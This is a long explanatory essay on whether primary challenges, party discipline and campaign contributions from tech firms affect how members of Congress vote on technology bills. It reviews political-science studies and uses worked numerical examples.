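# Primary challenges, party discipline and legislators' willingness to oppose the tech industry

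## How a tech bill reaches a vote and who can punish a legislator

Members of the U.S. Congress decide how far federal law constrains technology companies, on questions such as whether a search engine may favor its owner's other services, what social media platforms owe to the children who use them, and what rules bind crypto exchanges and AI developers. The companies lobby on almost all of these questions, and many of them, or their executives, spend money on elections. A member who votes against them may lose that money or see it go to an opponent. The vote may also anger the leaders of the member's own party or invite a primary challenge, in which someone from the same party tries to take the nomination. Reporters and campaigners routinely explain votes on tech bills by one or another of these pressures, but it is much harder to show that the explanation is right in a given case.

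Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over from the Republicans in January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also cites an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters called AI and data centers a major factor in how they voted.

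### What counts as opposing the tech industry

Opposing the tech industry means voting for a bill that the main firms affected lobby against, or voting against one that they seek. The second case matters because firms want laws too. Some want a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, circulated a draft federal safety bill that would have preempted some state AI laws, including California's transparency law for the most advanced models, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would revise the preemption wording.

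Tech companies are also divided. Platforms and app developers are on opposite sides of the Open App Markets Act, which would force Apple and Google to allow outside payment systems and apps from outside their stores. Spotify and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, are among its backers, according to Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn, Blumenthal, Lee, Klobuchar, and Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Antitrust Bill*. Meta sided with the developers in a separate dispute with Apple and Google over who must check users' ages, and set up a lobbying coalition with Spotify and the dating company Match Group, as Birnbaum (2025) reported in *Meta, app makers launch Washington lobby to fight Apple and Google*. AI firms differ over how much restraint to accept. When Anthropic's chief executive called in September 2026 for slower AI development, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitments, while the heads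 of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the call without promising anything similar, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

So the label describes a vote on a particular bill better than it describes a legislator. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, voted in committee in 2022 against a bill to stop large platforms from favoring their own products, but she is also a lead sponsor of the Open App Markets Act. A scorecard that added up "tech votes" would put her in the middle, which describes neither position.

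### The path of a bill

Suppose a House member writes a bill that would bar the largest online platforms from ranking their own products above those of the businesses that sell through them, and the platforms lobby against it. The bill would closely resemble the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Blackburn voted against.

Nobody can stop a member from introducing a bill. The sponsor then asks colleagues to cosponsor it, and since their names are public, tech firms soon know who their opponents are. The industry may object even before the text is out. When Senators Charles Grassley and Amy Klobuchar revived their online competition bill in June 2026, technology groups declared their opposition before the official announcement, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). Cosponsors may irritate some donors, but they risk little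 else if the bill doesn't advance, and most bills don't. For the same reason, a long list of cosponsors is weak evidence that they would all vote yes.

The Speaker then refers the bill to the committee that has jurisdiction over its subject. The chair of that committee, always a member of the majority party, picks the few bills that will get a hearing or a markup, the meeting at which members propose amendments and vote on whether to send the bill on. A chair who dislikes the platform bill can block it by not scheduling it. The Senate Judiciary Committee never took up the 2023 version of the real bill. Committee leaders have reason to protect this power, and Lau and colleagues note a November 2026 report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

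If the chair does call a markup, the committee will probably approve the bill. Committees rarely hold one unless they expect a majority to support the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). Opponents can still win over enough members to defeat it. Recorded committee votes are public, and a member who votes yes may be going against the wishes of a chair who also decides what happens to that member's other bills.

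A bill that clears committee goes onto a calendar, a list of measures eligible for the floor, and many never leave it. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills come up and how. They can use "suspension of the rules", which allows forty minutes of debate and no amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. If all 435 members vote, 146 noes defeat the bill. Or they can send it through the Rules Committee, which has nine majority members and four minority members and generally acts for the leadership. The committee writes the terms of debate, and if the House approves them, it takes up the bill, which needs a simple majority to pass. The leaders can also decline to schedule it. A member who publicly demands a vote they do not want antagonizes the people who influence committee seats and campaign help.

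Leaders usually want to know how members will vote before they commit floor time to a bill. The whip, a party officer who counts intended votes and presses members to follow the party, asks each of them where they stand. If too few support the platform bill, leaders can drop it based on these private answers. Its supporters have then taken a risk only with their leaders, since voters and donors ordinarily never see the count.

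A roll-call vote makes each legislator's choice public because the clerk records it by name. The House takes some votes by voice, which leaves no record of how each member voted, but it takes many by electronic device. Once the votes are published, a donor, a party leader or a prospective challenger can look up how any member voted and use that information.

Then the bill goes to the Senate, where it is easier to stop. Supporters can bring up a bill quickly by asking for unanimous consent, but one objection defeats the request. Otherwise they have to end debate through a cloture vote, which usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill that the majority favors. The Democrats have 56 seats, four short of 60. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. The Open App Markets Act passed the Senate Judiciary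 Committee in 2022 but never came up for a vote, according to Engadget's *US senators reintroduce bill to open Apple and Google's app stores*.

Both chambers must pass the same text. In June 2026 the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 to 117, but left out the "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to guard young users against harm, which senators call essential (Stanciuc 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A representative could please parents by voting for that package, which omitted the provision that platforms might mind most. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. All of this has to happen within the two-year Congress in which the sponsor introduced the bill, or the process starts again. Supporters of the platform bill may therefore take all the political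 damage of a yes vote and still get no law.

### Who can punish a member

The voters who can most easily remove a member are often those of the member's own party. State law affects how many people can vote in that party's primary. A closed primary is limited to voters affiliated with the party, while an open primary lets any voter choose either party's ballot. The Election Assistance Commission's *Primary Election Types* (2025) lists ten states, plus the District of Columbia, with closed primaries, and 22 with primaries open to everyone or at least to unaffiliated voters. Another 13 have mixed rules; in some of them, each state party decides whether to admit unaffiliated voters. The remaining five use other systems.

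California and Washington, two of those five, hold top-two primaries, in which all candidates appear on one ballot and the two with the most votes go on to November, whatever their party. A Democratic incumbent there may face a fellow Democrat in both elections, and Republicans and independents vote in the second one too. A challenger campaigning against the incumbent's vote on a tech bill would need an argument that persuades all of these voters, whereas in a closed primary the challenger has to persuade only committed members of one party.

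A safe district is one that a single party reliably wins, so its primary in effect decides the seat. More than 90 percent of House seats were relatively safe for one party by May 2026, according to Michigan Public's *How single-party primary elections are reshaping Congress* (2026). Unite America, a group that campaigns for nonpartisan primaries, calculates that 7 percent of voting-age Americans, or 18.1 million of 260 million, elected 87 percent of the House in 2024. The group has an interest in a small figure, and the share would be larger if it counted only people who voted. Still, a member from a safe district has good reason to think about the primary first. This produces cross-pressured votes, on which the member's primary voters and general-election voters want opposite things.

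The 2026 elections showed that even seats that seem safe can be lost in a general election. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026). Bryan Steil, a Wisconsin Republican who had won four times by at least nine points, lost by nearly four. ABC News' *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026) describes a Texas race for an open seat that no Democrat had won since 2012. Republican primary voters picked a gun enthusiast with a YouTube following, and the Democrat won by eight points. A member who attends only to primary voters can therefore lose the general election in an unusual year.

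Corporations have been banned from giving directly to federal candidates since 1907. They give through a political action committee (PAC), which collects money from employees and passes limited sums to campaigns. The Federal Election Commission's *Contribution limits* for 2025–26 allow an established PAC to give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so the usual maximum is $10,000, and a candidate would need that much from 100 PACs to raise $1 million. A PAC that wants to punish a member can stop giving, or give the same small sum to a rival. Around 2019, ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, compared the five largest tech companies and found that Apple had no PAC and the other four gave to both parties.

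A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums, including money directly from corporate treasuries. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with them, but it can make independent expenditures, buying its own advertising for or against a candidate. One company could thus give a super PAC $10 million to defeat a supporter of the platform bill, and the advertisements need not mention technology. A super PAC can also spend in a primary, where the electorate is small, so a member can face the combined threat of a challenger and super PAC spending.

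### Inferring motive from a vote

Suppose the platform bill reaches the floor and a Republican from a safe district votes no. The roll call does not record his reason. He may believe the bill is bad policy, have constituents who work in a platform's warehouse or data center, value a firm's contributions, be following his leaders, or fear that a super PAC will finance a challenger. Contributions do not settle the question, because firms have good reason to give to members who already agree with them. A change in the chamber's overall voting does not settle it either, because it can come from an incentive effect, in which sitting members change how they vote, or a selection effect, in which different people get elected. If a super PAC helps a supporter of the industry unseat a critic, for example, the seat's votes can change without any legislator changing their mind.

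A legislator who sides with the platforms and later loses a primary did not necessarily lose because of that vote. Senator John Cornyn of Texas was among the six Republicans who voted against the platform bill in committee in 2022, and in May 2026 he lost the Republican nomination to the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton. But National Journal's *Measuring the anti-incumbent wave* (2026), which counts two senators and 12 House members who lost renomination that year, names Donald Trump's influence and the redrawing of districts as the main forces in competitive Republican primaries.

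A second difficulty is that most of the informative votes never happen. In 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a version of the platform bill by 24 to 20, with members of both parties on each side. That put 44 representatives on record, but the bill got no further, so the other 391 never had to vote on it. The votes that do happen are a skewed sample, since chairs and leaders mostly bring up bills they expect to pass. A study that uses only roll calls will miss the bills that the industry defeated early, and may underestimate the industry's influence. It could also err the other way, because a chair may shelve a bill for lack of time or enthusiasm, without any firm having asked.

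Successful threats are hard to detect because nobody has to carry them out. If a super PAC threatens to spend against any supporter of the platform bill and every wavering member backs off, its spending reports will show nothing. *Anticipating Trouble*, by Wallner and Kamarck, reports that 2.8 percent of members seeking reelection since 1970 lost a primary. That figure is equally consistent with members having little to fear from primaries and with members fearing them so much that they never give a challenger an opening. The paper quotes Robert Boatright, a political scientist, who holds that nobody can conclusively measure whether incumbents change their behavior to ward off challengers.

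Conclusive proof is probably out of reach, but partial tests are possible because primaries, money and party leaders should leave different evidence. If primaries matter, a member's votes should shift when the risk of a challenge rises or falls, for example after a state changes its primary rules or the member decides to retire. If money matters, votes should shift after firms give or threaten to spend, among members who had not already sided with the industry. Pressure from party leaders should show up partly in close votes, when wavering members vote with the party, and partly in which bills never get a vote.

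## Does fear of a primary change how members vote?

Members of Congress rarely lose primaries, but some say their colleagues fear being challenged in one. When Wallner and Kamarck interviewed members in 2018, a southern Democrat said that Republicans "live in mortal fear of being primaried", and a western Democrat compared the problem to an infection that was creeping into the Democratic side too. Only 2.8 percent of the members who had sought reelection since 1970 had lost a primary, and about a third had faced no competitive primary.

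Unusually many incumbents lost primaries in 2026, but defeat was still rare. By late August, Ballotpedia (2026) had counted 11 House incumbents who lost, or 2.5 percent of the chamber and a somewhat larger share of the members who ran. Ten of them lost to challengers who were not incumbents, which tied 2022 for the most such defeats since at least 2014, according to *Ten U.S. House incumbents have lost primaries to non-incumbents this year* (Bonatesta, 2026). The 12 representatives and senators beaten by mid-August lost by an average of 16 points, according to *Incumbent Defeats Mount As 2026 Primaries Unfold* (Ellis, 2026).

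A colleague watching these races would have had plenty to worry about besides roll-call votes. Five of the seven House Democrats who had lost by then were past retirement age, and three lost to younger opponents affiliated with the Democratic Socialists of America, according to Axios' *Older Democrats walloped by midterms anti-establishment revolt* (2026). Al Green lost to a fellow congressman because Texas's new map put them both in one district. Dan Crenshaw, one of the best-known House Republicans, was 18 points behind when the Associated Press called his race, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. His opponent had accused him of not being loyal enough to Donald Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crenshaw loss and other early primaries show warning signs for incumbents* (2026).

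Rare defeats can still change behavior. Wallner and Kamarck borrow a comparison with the presidential veto, which is also rare but still affects what Congress does. They explain the 2.8 percent by saying that members adapt early and so seldom lose. But much of the adapting that members described, such as going home every weekend and attending events, had nothing to do with votes. When one member discussed the 2018 defeat of Joe Crowley, a senior New York Democrat, the member's first comment was that Crowley had moved out of the district. These accounts come from informal interviews, and politicians like to describe themselves as attentive.

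The paper's evidence on votes consists mostly of individual cases. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, voted the same way as his more conservative Kentucky colleague Rand Paul on 71 percent of contested roll calls in 2011–12. The figure rose to 85 percent in 2013–14, the Congress of McConnell's own primary, and fell to 67 percent afterwards. The Club for Growth, a conservative group that funds primary challengers, rated Orrin Hatch of Utah at 69 percent in 2008, 99 percent in 2011, just before his primary, and 44 percent in 2014. The swings are large, but each Congress votes on different bills, and McConnell became majority leader in 2015, which changed both his job and the Senate's agenda. The two senators were also chosen for their swings, so their records are weak evidence about the other 98.

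### Using the primary calendar

Fowler and Fu (2026), in *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?*, avoid both problems by comparing members who vote on the same bills at the same time. They use about 8 million individual votes from 1995 to 2022. States hold congressional primaries on different dates, from early March to September, so for six months of every election year some members have already won their nomination while others still have a primary ahead. States with early primaries do not differ in any obvious way from those with late ones by size, region, wealth or party.

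They call a vote "extreme" when a Republican takes the conservative side or a Democrat the liberal side. This definition is broad enough to include 78 percent of House votes. Members can also cast an extreme vote while opposing most of their party, as when a Republican votes against a bill that all Democrats and most Republicans support.

Their regression has this form:

*extreme vote = β × after primary + the member's average in that Congress + the party's average on that bill + error*

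"After primary" is 1 if the member's primary date has passed and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of interest. The two averages are called fixed effects. The member's average controls for some legislators always being more conservative or liberal than others. The party's average on each bill controls for some bills splitting a party and others uniting it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas Republican takes the conservative side on 80 percent of votes before the March primary and 77 percent in the months after it. A Florida Republican, whose primary is in August, goes from 80 to 78 percent on the same bills. Two points of the Texan's drop probably reflect the bills, since the Floridian's rate fell by the same amount. The remaining point is the estimated effect of the primary being over. This estimate is valid only if the two members' voting would otherwise have changed by the same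 amount. Fowler and Fu checked whether members' voting diverged in the months before a primary and found no sign of it in the House. Their Senate estimates are too imprecise to show whether it did there.

After their primaries, House members were 0.23 percentage points less likely to cast an extreme vote, and senators were 0.69 points less likely. In 1,000 roll calls, that comes to about two votes for a representative and seven for a senator. Both effects are statistically significant. For comparison, House Republicans were 55 points more likely than House Democrats to vote conservatively. If every member of both parties always voted as they do after a primary, that gap would shrink by 0.46 points, or about 1 percent. Members' likelihood of voting with their party's majority changed even less, with a statistically insignificant drop of 0.15 points in the House and no drop in the Senate.

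The effect should be larger where the threat is larger, and in the House it is. These are Fowler and Fu's estimates of the fall in extreme votes after the primary, in percentage points:

| Members | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| No primary challenger | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Primary challenger | 0.39 | 1.56 |
| Challenger raised $50,000 or less | 0.36 | 2.01 |
| Challenger raised more than $50,000 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
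| Well-funded challenger, more extreme than the member | 0.91 | 1.21 |
| Retiring | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Not retiring | 0.23 | 1.02 |

For House members with a well-funded challenger on their more extreme flank, the estimated effect is four times the average, but still only nine votes in a thousand. None of the differences between groups of House members is statistically significant, so the pattern could be due to chance. Only one of 28 such comparisons across the two chambers was significant, about as many as chance alone would produce.

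A retiring member has no primary to fear, so the date should make no difference to how they vote. The estimated effect for retiring members is not significant, but in the House it is almost the same as for everyone else and only less precise, which is awkward for the theory. The Senate figures fit the theory better.

The type of primary mattered less than reformers might expect. The House effect was 0.01 points in closed-primary states and 0.32 elsewhere, the opposite of what we would expect if committed partisans exerted the most pressure. The Senate estimates showed the opposite pattern, and noise could explain both results, according to the paper. In states with nonpartisan primaries, such as California, the estimates have the opposite sign but are too imprecise to interpret. Changing primary rules may have more effect on who gets elected than on how members vote. After Alaska adopted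 a top-four primary, at least six moderates who would have lost under the old rules won there in 2022, according to estimates by political scientist Laurel Harbridge-Yong and her colleagues, reported in *Do U.S. Elections Have a Primary Problem?* (Northwestern University Institute for Policy Research, 2025).

### Fear that lasts all year

Fowler and Fu acknowledge a serious limit to their design, which may understate the full effect of primaries on sitting members. A House member who wins a primary faces the next one two years later. If that prospect keeps the member equally cautious every month, the member's votes look the same before and after the primary, and the caution becomes part of the member's own average. Fowler and Fu argue, however, that voters put more weight on recent behavior, so the pressure should ease at least somewhat after the primary.

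They also looked at members who were probably running for the last time and so would face no further primary threat after that year's primary. They predicted this from each member's age and the partisan lean of the state or district. Among senators with more than a 90 percent chance of not running again, extreme votes fell by about 4 points, and the data rule out a fall of more than roughly 6. From this they conclude that primaries explain at most 20 percent of polarization in Congress. This bound is much looser than the headline figure of 1 percent, and it comes from a small group of mostly elderly senators.

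Filing deadlines offer another test. No challenger can enter the race after the deadline, so a member who votes to scare off challengers has most reason to do it before then and could relax afterwards. Fowler and Fu found no sign of this. Senators' votes did not detectably change. House members' votes became slightly more extreme after the deadline, by 0.24 points, and returned to the earlier level once the primary was over. Oddly, that increase was clearest among members without a challenger, and Fowler and Fu suspect it may be noise. It still matters for the main result, because an unopposed member secures the nomination on filing day. When they measured from the day each member was sure of the nomination, the House effect shrank to 0.09 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the Senate effect was 0.91 points.

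An average over all roll calls could also hide a large change on a few of them. If a member casts 1,000 votes in a Congress and an advocacy group bases its scorecard on 20 of them, switching sides on ten of those 20 moves the overall average by one point but changes half the votes that a challenger would mention. This may be why Hatch's ratings swung so far. Fowler and Fu's results are some evidence against this explanation, since the House effect was not much larger on close votes (0.26 points) than on lopsided ones (0.18), and it was 0.19 on the majority party's priority bills. But primary voters do not necessarily hear about close votes.

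Members may also avoid dangerous votes. "Sometimes members just want to punt issues until after the election," a Republican told Wallner and Kamarck. A vote that leaders postpone for this reason does not appear in the data. Members can also miss a vote. Fowler and Fu found that absences in the House rose by 0.6 points, more than twice the main effect, between the filing deadline and the primary. But moderates were no more likely than others to be absent, so most of the absentees were probably campaigning.

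### Why earlier studies disagree

Robert Boatright found in 2013 that competitive primaries did not affect roll-call voting. As Fowler and Fu point out, he relied on DW-NOMINATE, a standard score that uses legislators' votes to place them on a left-right scale. The score does not let a member's position vary freely over time, so it would barely change if a senator moved right for six months and then moved back. His result is some evidence against lasting shifts, but little evidence about temporary ones.

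Meyer (2022), in *Getting "Primaried" in the Senate*, found that senators with a primary challenger voted more often with their party's leaders, and that strong challengers produced the largest change. By contrast, Caitlin Jewitt and Sarah Treul (2019) found that majority-party members who had beaten an extreme challenger voted with their party less often in the next Congress. Minority-party members did not change their voting overall, but sided with their party more often on the most important votes.

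These results conflict partly because voting with the party signals different things in the majority and the minority. Majority leaders often have to compromise to pass bills, so a Republican who has just fought off a challenger from the right can show that they are conservative by voting against the leadership. Jewitt and Treul interpret their finding this way. In the minority, voting with the party usually means opposing the majority's bills, so loyalty and ideological purity coincide. The studies also differ in timing, since Meyer's senators were approaching a primary and Jewitt and Treul's members had survived one.

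Meyer's result is harder to reconcile with Fowler and Fu's, because they found no change in senators' party loyalty after the primary. The most likely reason is that, according to Fowler and Fu, none of the earlier studies accounts for differences between the bills that come up before a primary and those that come up after it. If leaders schedule more party-line votes in the spring of an election year, every senator will look more loyal then, even if none has changed. Fowler and Fu's estimate therefore deserves more weight, at least as a measure of what changes when the primary is over. Primary pressure may also affect actions with lower stakes than votes, such as cosponsoring bills. Their review cites Richard Barton, who found in 2023 that members with an extreme challenger were more likely to cosponsor partisan bills.

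### When primary voters disagree with everyone else

A senator who always sided with primary voters would show no effect in Fowler and Fu's data. In a working paper, *The Electoral Challenge of Balancing Primary and General Electorates*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong (2023) study which electorate senators side with and which they would benefit from siding with. They focus on cross-pressured votes, where the majority view among primary voters differs from the majority view among general election voters.

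They begin with the effect of alignment, meaning how much an incumbent gains when voters agree with the incumbent's positions. It is the incumbent's margin of victory among voters who agree, minus the margin among voters who disagree. They then multiply it by how lopsided opinion is:

*change in margin from voting yes instead of no = effect of alignment × (share of voters in favor − share against)*

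A legislator estimates how much a roll-call vote would help or hurt them in the primary and in the general election, and has more reason to please the electorate where the net effect is larger. Primary voters can therefore matter more if they agree with each other more than general-election voters do, or if they care more about the incumbent's record.

For the first, the authors used a 2016 survey of 64,600 Americans to compare the two electorates' opinions on 21 issues for every sitting senator. In 72 percent of the 2,100 combinations of senator and issue, both electorates wanted the same thing. In 73 percent of the remaining 596, primary voters were the more united group.

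For the second, they ran an experiment in July 2021 and analyzed the answers of 10,953 voters. Each participant read about an invented senator who took the participant's side on three issues, or the opposite side on all three, and then chose between the senator and a challenger. Agreement raised the senator's margin by 89 points in a primary and by 53 in a general election. Participants who vote in both kinds of election were randomly asked about one or the other, and the gap among them was similar, 90 points against 48, so it does not come simply from more opinionated people turning out for primaries. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters have to go by something other than party, such as the incumbent's record.

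Together, the two parts of the paper indicate that a senator would do better to side with primary voters in 84 percent of the cross-pressured cases. The estimated effects of alignment are certainly too large, as the paper acknowledges, because real voters seldom get a neat list of an incumbent's positions, and in pilot studies a single issue had a much smaller effect than three. But the conclusion depends more on the ratio between the primary and general-election effects than on their size. If alignment matters equally in both elections, the share falls to 73 percent, and if the two effects are swapped, so that general-election voters care far more, it is still 56 percent.

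The pattern is similar but weaker in actual votes. On eight Senate roll calls that matched the survey questions, cross-pressured senators sided with their primary voters 66 percent of the time. Fear of a primary could explain this, but so could conviction, since a party's voters tend to nominate people who agree with them, or pressure from party leaders, who often want the same vote. All eight votes were on guns, abortion, immigration, health care or carbon emissions, issues on which voters already hold strong views and the parties have taken clear sides.

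### A worked example for a tech bill

Suppose a Republican senator has to vote on the platform bill. In this invented case, 62 percent of the senator's primary voters support the bill and 38 percent are against it, a difference of 24 points. In the general electorate 44 percent support it and 56 percent do not, a difference of minus 12. Using the effects from the experiment, a yes vote instead of a no gives:

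- primary: 0.89 × 24 = a margin 21.4 points larger
- general election: 0.529 × −12 = a margin 6.3 points smaller

Because 21.4 is larger than 6.3, the formula favors a yes vote, against the platforms. If primary voters were more evenly split, at 53 to 47, the primary gain would drop to 5.3 points and the formula would favor a no vote.

The formula leaves out how close each election is likely to be, as the paper notes. A senator who expects to win the primary by 40 points and the general election by 4 gains nothing useful from winning the primary by 61, but would lose the seat if the general election margin fell by 6.3 points. Primaries therefore have the most influence on members with a safe general election, who make up most of the House.

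The numbers are also far too big for most tech bills. If the vote on the platform bill mattered to voters only a tenth as much as the three positions in the experiment, an incumbent who voted yes would gain about 2 points in the primary and lose about 0.6 in the general election. By the formula, a yes vote would still be the better choice, but few incumbents would worry much about either effect.

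### Ideological threats and threats backed by money

These studies measure ideological pressure from voters or activists who think a member is too moderate. Tech bills fit poorly on a liberal-conservative scale because some, like the platform bill, split both parties. Fowler and Fu's method counts a position as conservative if Republicans favor it more than Democrats do, so a Republican who supports the bill because conservatives distrust Google might be recorded as casting a moderate vote.

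If primary voters want the platforms regulated, as in the worked example, fear of a primary pushes the senator to vote against the platforms. Ordinary primary pressure helps the tech industry only on bills that primary voters dislike, for instance because they associate the bills with the other party.

Ideological groups can say openly what they are punishing. When the Club for Growth tried to unseat the Republican senator Arlen Specter, its president, Stephen Moore, said a win would serve notice on three other moderates he named. Richard Lugar of Indiana, who lost his 2012 primary, described the groups that opposed him as carrying out "a purification exercise to enhance their influence over other Republican legislators", in a speech quoted in *Congressional Primaries* (West 2016). West studied three decades of campaign money and found that donations from outside ideological groups affected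 primary results and often went to the opponents of moderate incumbents. But after periods of heavy targeting, members' voting records matched the views of their states and districts more closely. The typical incumbent was not in more danger, either. The median Republican senator with a primary challenger won by 65 points between 1962 and 2008, and by 69 in 2010 and 2012, when the Tea Party movement was at its height and was thought to be purging moderates.

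The donors behind such campaigns may be more ideological than the voters. *How Do General Election Incentives Affect the Visible and Invisible Primary?* (2023) covers 7,100 House primaries from 1980 to 2016. It reports that primary voters consider who could win in November, but finds no clear evidence that contributors do.

An industry whose wishes are unpopular with primary voters has to threaten members by paying for advertisements about other subjects, such as immigration or the incumbent's age. An advertisement saying that a senator voted to regulate Google would help the senator. Voters may not know why the industry is spending the money, but the member does. Crypto companies' super PAC mostly avoided the subject of crypto in the primaries where it helped defeat its targets, and an AI industry super PAC entered the 2026 primary in New York's 12th district against a sponsor of state AI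 legislation. Even when voters are not already angry at a member, a president can also threaten a primary challenge, as Trump did with Thomas Massie of Kentucky.

*Issues, Endorsements, and Vote Choice*, a survey that followed 31,254 people through the 2024 primaries and general elections in 27 districts, found that primary voters have trouble working out which candidate shares their views because the candidates all belong to one party. Primaries suit this kind of campaign because advertising can fill that gap. Money may help a challenger even before it is spent, since Harbridge-Yong's surveys show that primary voters, especially Republicans, treat fundraising as a sign that a candidate can win in November. A large campaign fund does not fully protect an incumbent. A western congressman told Wallner and Kamarck that raising money "won't give you help because the challenger can raise money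 from a super pac".

The less primary voters care about a tech issue, the less an industry has to spend to outweigh them. In the worked example, using the experiment's inflated effects, the platforms would have to convince the senator that a yes vote would bring a campaign that took away more than 21 points in the primary. If voters hardly notice the bill, a credible threat to take away 3 points would outweigh the 2 points gained from the vote. A threat of 3 points would still mean little to a senator who expects to win by 40.

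Repeating Fowler and Fu's analysis on tech votes would not be enough to test whether fear of a primary changes how members vote on tech bills. They needed 7 million House votes to detect a shift of 0.23 points. Twenty roll calls on tech bills would supply at most 8,700 votes. A rough scaling of their margin of error suggests that the method could not detect a shift smaller than 4 or 5 points with that many votes.

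## Contributions from tech firms and votes in Congress

Campaign money is easier to trace than fear of a primary, because federal candidates must disclose their donors. Their filings show that nearly every member who oversees the tech industry has accepted money connected with it, but it is much harder to tell whether the money changes votes.

### How the money reaches members

A tech company's PAC can usually give a candidate $10,000 over a primary and a general election. It can also give a party committee $15,000 a year, according to *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025), a survey of how large companies influence politics. The company may also pay its PAC's running costs. Members of Congress can set up leadership PACs to finance other candidates, so a firm's gift to a committee chair's leadership PAC may end up helping the chair's colleagues.

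Employees, executives and lobbyists also give under their own names, and it is often unclear whether they are acting for themselves or the company. Teso (2025), cited by Bombardini and Trebbi, found that company directors and executives supply 19 percent of all federal campaign donations. These donors gave 11 percent more to members of Congress who joined committees that mattered to their firm. At least some of their giving therefore reflects the firm's interests, but the 11 percent figure does not show how much.

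According to Public Citizen's *Big Tech, Big Cash*, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google accounted for nearly $16.5 million in contributions during the 2020 election cycle, a third more than in the previous cycle. The consumer advocacy group counted gifts from corporate PACs, from lobbyists, and from employees who gave at least $1,000 to one recipient. The four companies spent $108 million on lobbying, which does not go to members' campaigns.

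In the first quarter of 2026, Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying, Google's parent company Alphabet $4.1 million, Microsoft $2.6 million, Anthropic and ByteDance $1.6 million each, Nvidia $1.3 million and OpenAI $1 million. These figures come from Issue One, a group that tracks money in politics, and were reported in *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* (2026), a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which is critical of the industry. The $653 million in the title is Public Citizen's total for several companies' political donations of all kinds, so it does not show what members of Congress received. In total, 11 tech and AI companies spent $20 million on lobbying that quarter, and they had put more than $190 million into super PACs for the midterms. A PAC that gave the legal maximum to all 535 members of Congress would spend $5.35 million, less than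 Meta spent on lobbying that quarter.

### Recipients on both sides of a vote

Public Citizen found that 134 of the 142 members (94 percent) of the four committees with jurisdiction over antitrust and privacy had received money from a PAC or lobbyist of one of the four companies in the 2020 cycle. The committees were the House and Senate Judiciary Committees, House Energy and Commerce, and Senate Commerce. The contributions totaled about $3.2 million, or roughly $24,000 per recipient, with slightly more going to Democrats than to Republicans. The share of members receiving money would probably be lower if lobbyists' contributions were excluded, and lobbyists may have other clients and political loyalties of their own.

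Only eight members across all four committees had received no contributions, so whether members received money cannot explain why they vote differently. When the House Judiciary Committee narrowly approved the platform bill in 2021, there were almost certainly recipients on both sides. Public Citizen acknowledges that some recipients carried out the most thorough investigations of the industry in decades and introduced the boldest bills against it. Comparing members who received large and small amounts, or the same member's votes before and after the money arrived, would be more useful.

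### Do contributions change votes?

Comparing how much members receive with how they vote can mislead. If a company gives most to members who have always taken its side, contributions and votes will match even if the money had no effect, because the members' positions attracted the money (reverse causation). A company may also reward a member after a helpful vote. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that the bias can also run the other way. If donors concentrate on wavering members and ignore safe allies, the members who receive the most money will look less loyal than those who receive none, which could hide a real effect.

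*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and congressional votes. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donor's side. Party or ideology mattered in almost every study.

They also ran their own test on House members' votes from 1978 to 1994. Their measure was a score from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which shows how often a member sided with it on the 12 to 20 bills it considered most important in each Congress. Their strictest version has this form:

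*Chamber score = β × corporate PAC money + γ × union PAC money + the member's average + the year's average + error*

The member's average deals with the most obvious kind of reverse causation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one representative receives $100,000 from corporate PACs and scores 80, while another receives $20,000 and scores 40. Comparing the two suggests that an extra $80,000 raises a score by 40 points. But if the first representative's contributions fall to $60,000 in the next Congress and the score stays at 80, the PACs probably gave because of views the representative already held. With each member's average included, β reflects only changes in the same member over time.

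The estimated effects shrank as the controls improved. The table converts the results into points on the 100-point score:

| What the test controls for | Extra $60,000 from corporate PACs | Extra $50,000 from union PACs |
|---|---|---|
| Party and the district's partisan lean | +1.9 | −5.7 |
| Party and the district's average score | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| The member's own average score | +0.1 | −0.7 |

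Neither figure in the last row is statistically distinguishable from zero, but a change in the representative's party moved the score by more than 30 points.

This is good evidence that ordinary PAC gifts do not shift a member's overall record. It is weaker evidence about a single bill, because a firm that swayed a member on the one vote it cared about in a Congress would hardly change an average of 12 to 20 votes. The test would also miss the effect of a contribution that stayed the same every cycle, just as it would miss a constant fear of a primary, because either effect would already be part of the member's average. And the test counts only PAC money, which made up 29 percent of all spending in the 2008 House races, according to *How Much Can the U.S. Congress Resist Political Money?* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2020).

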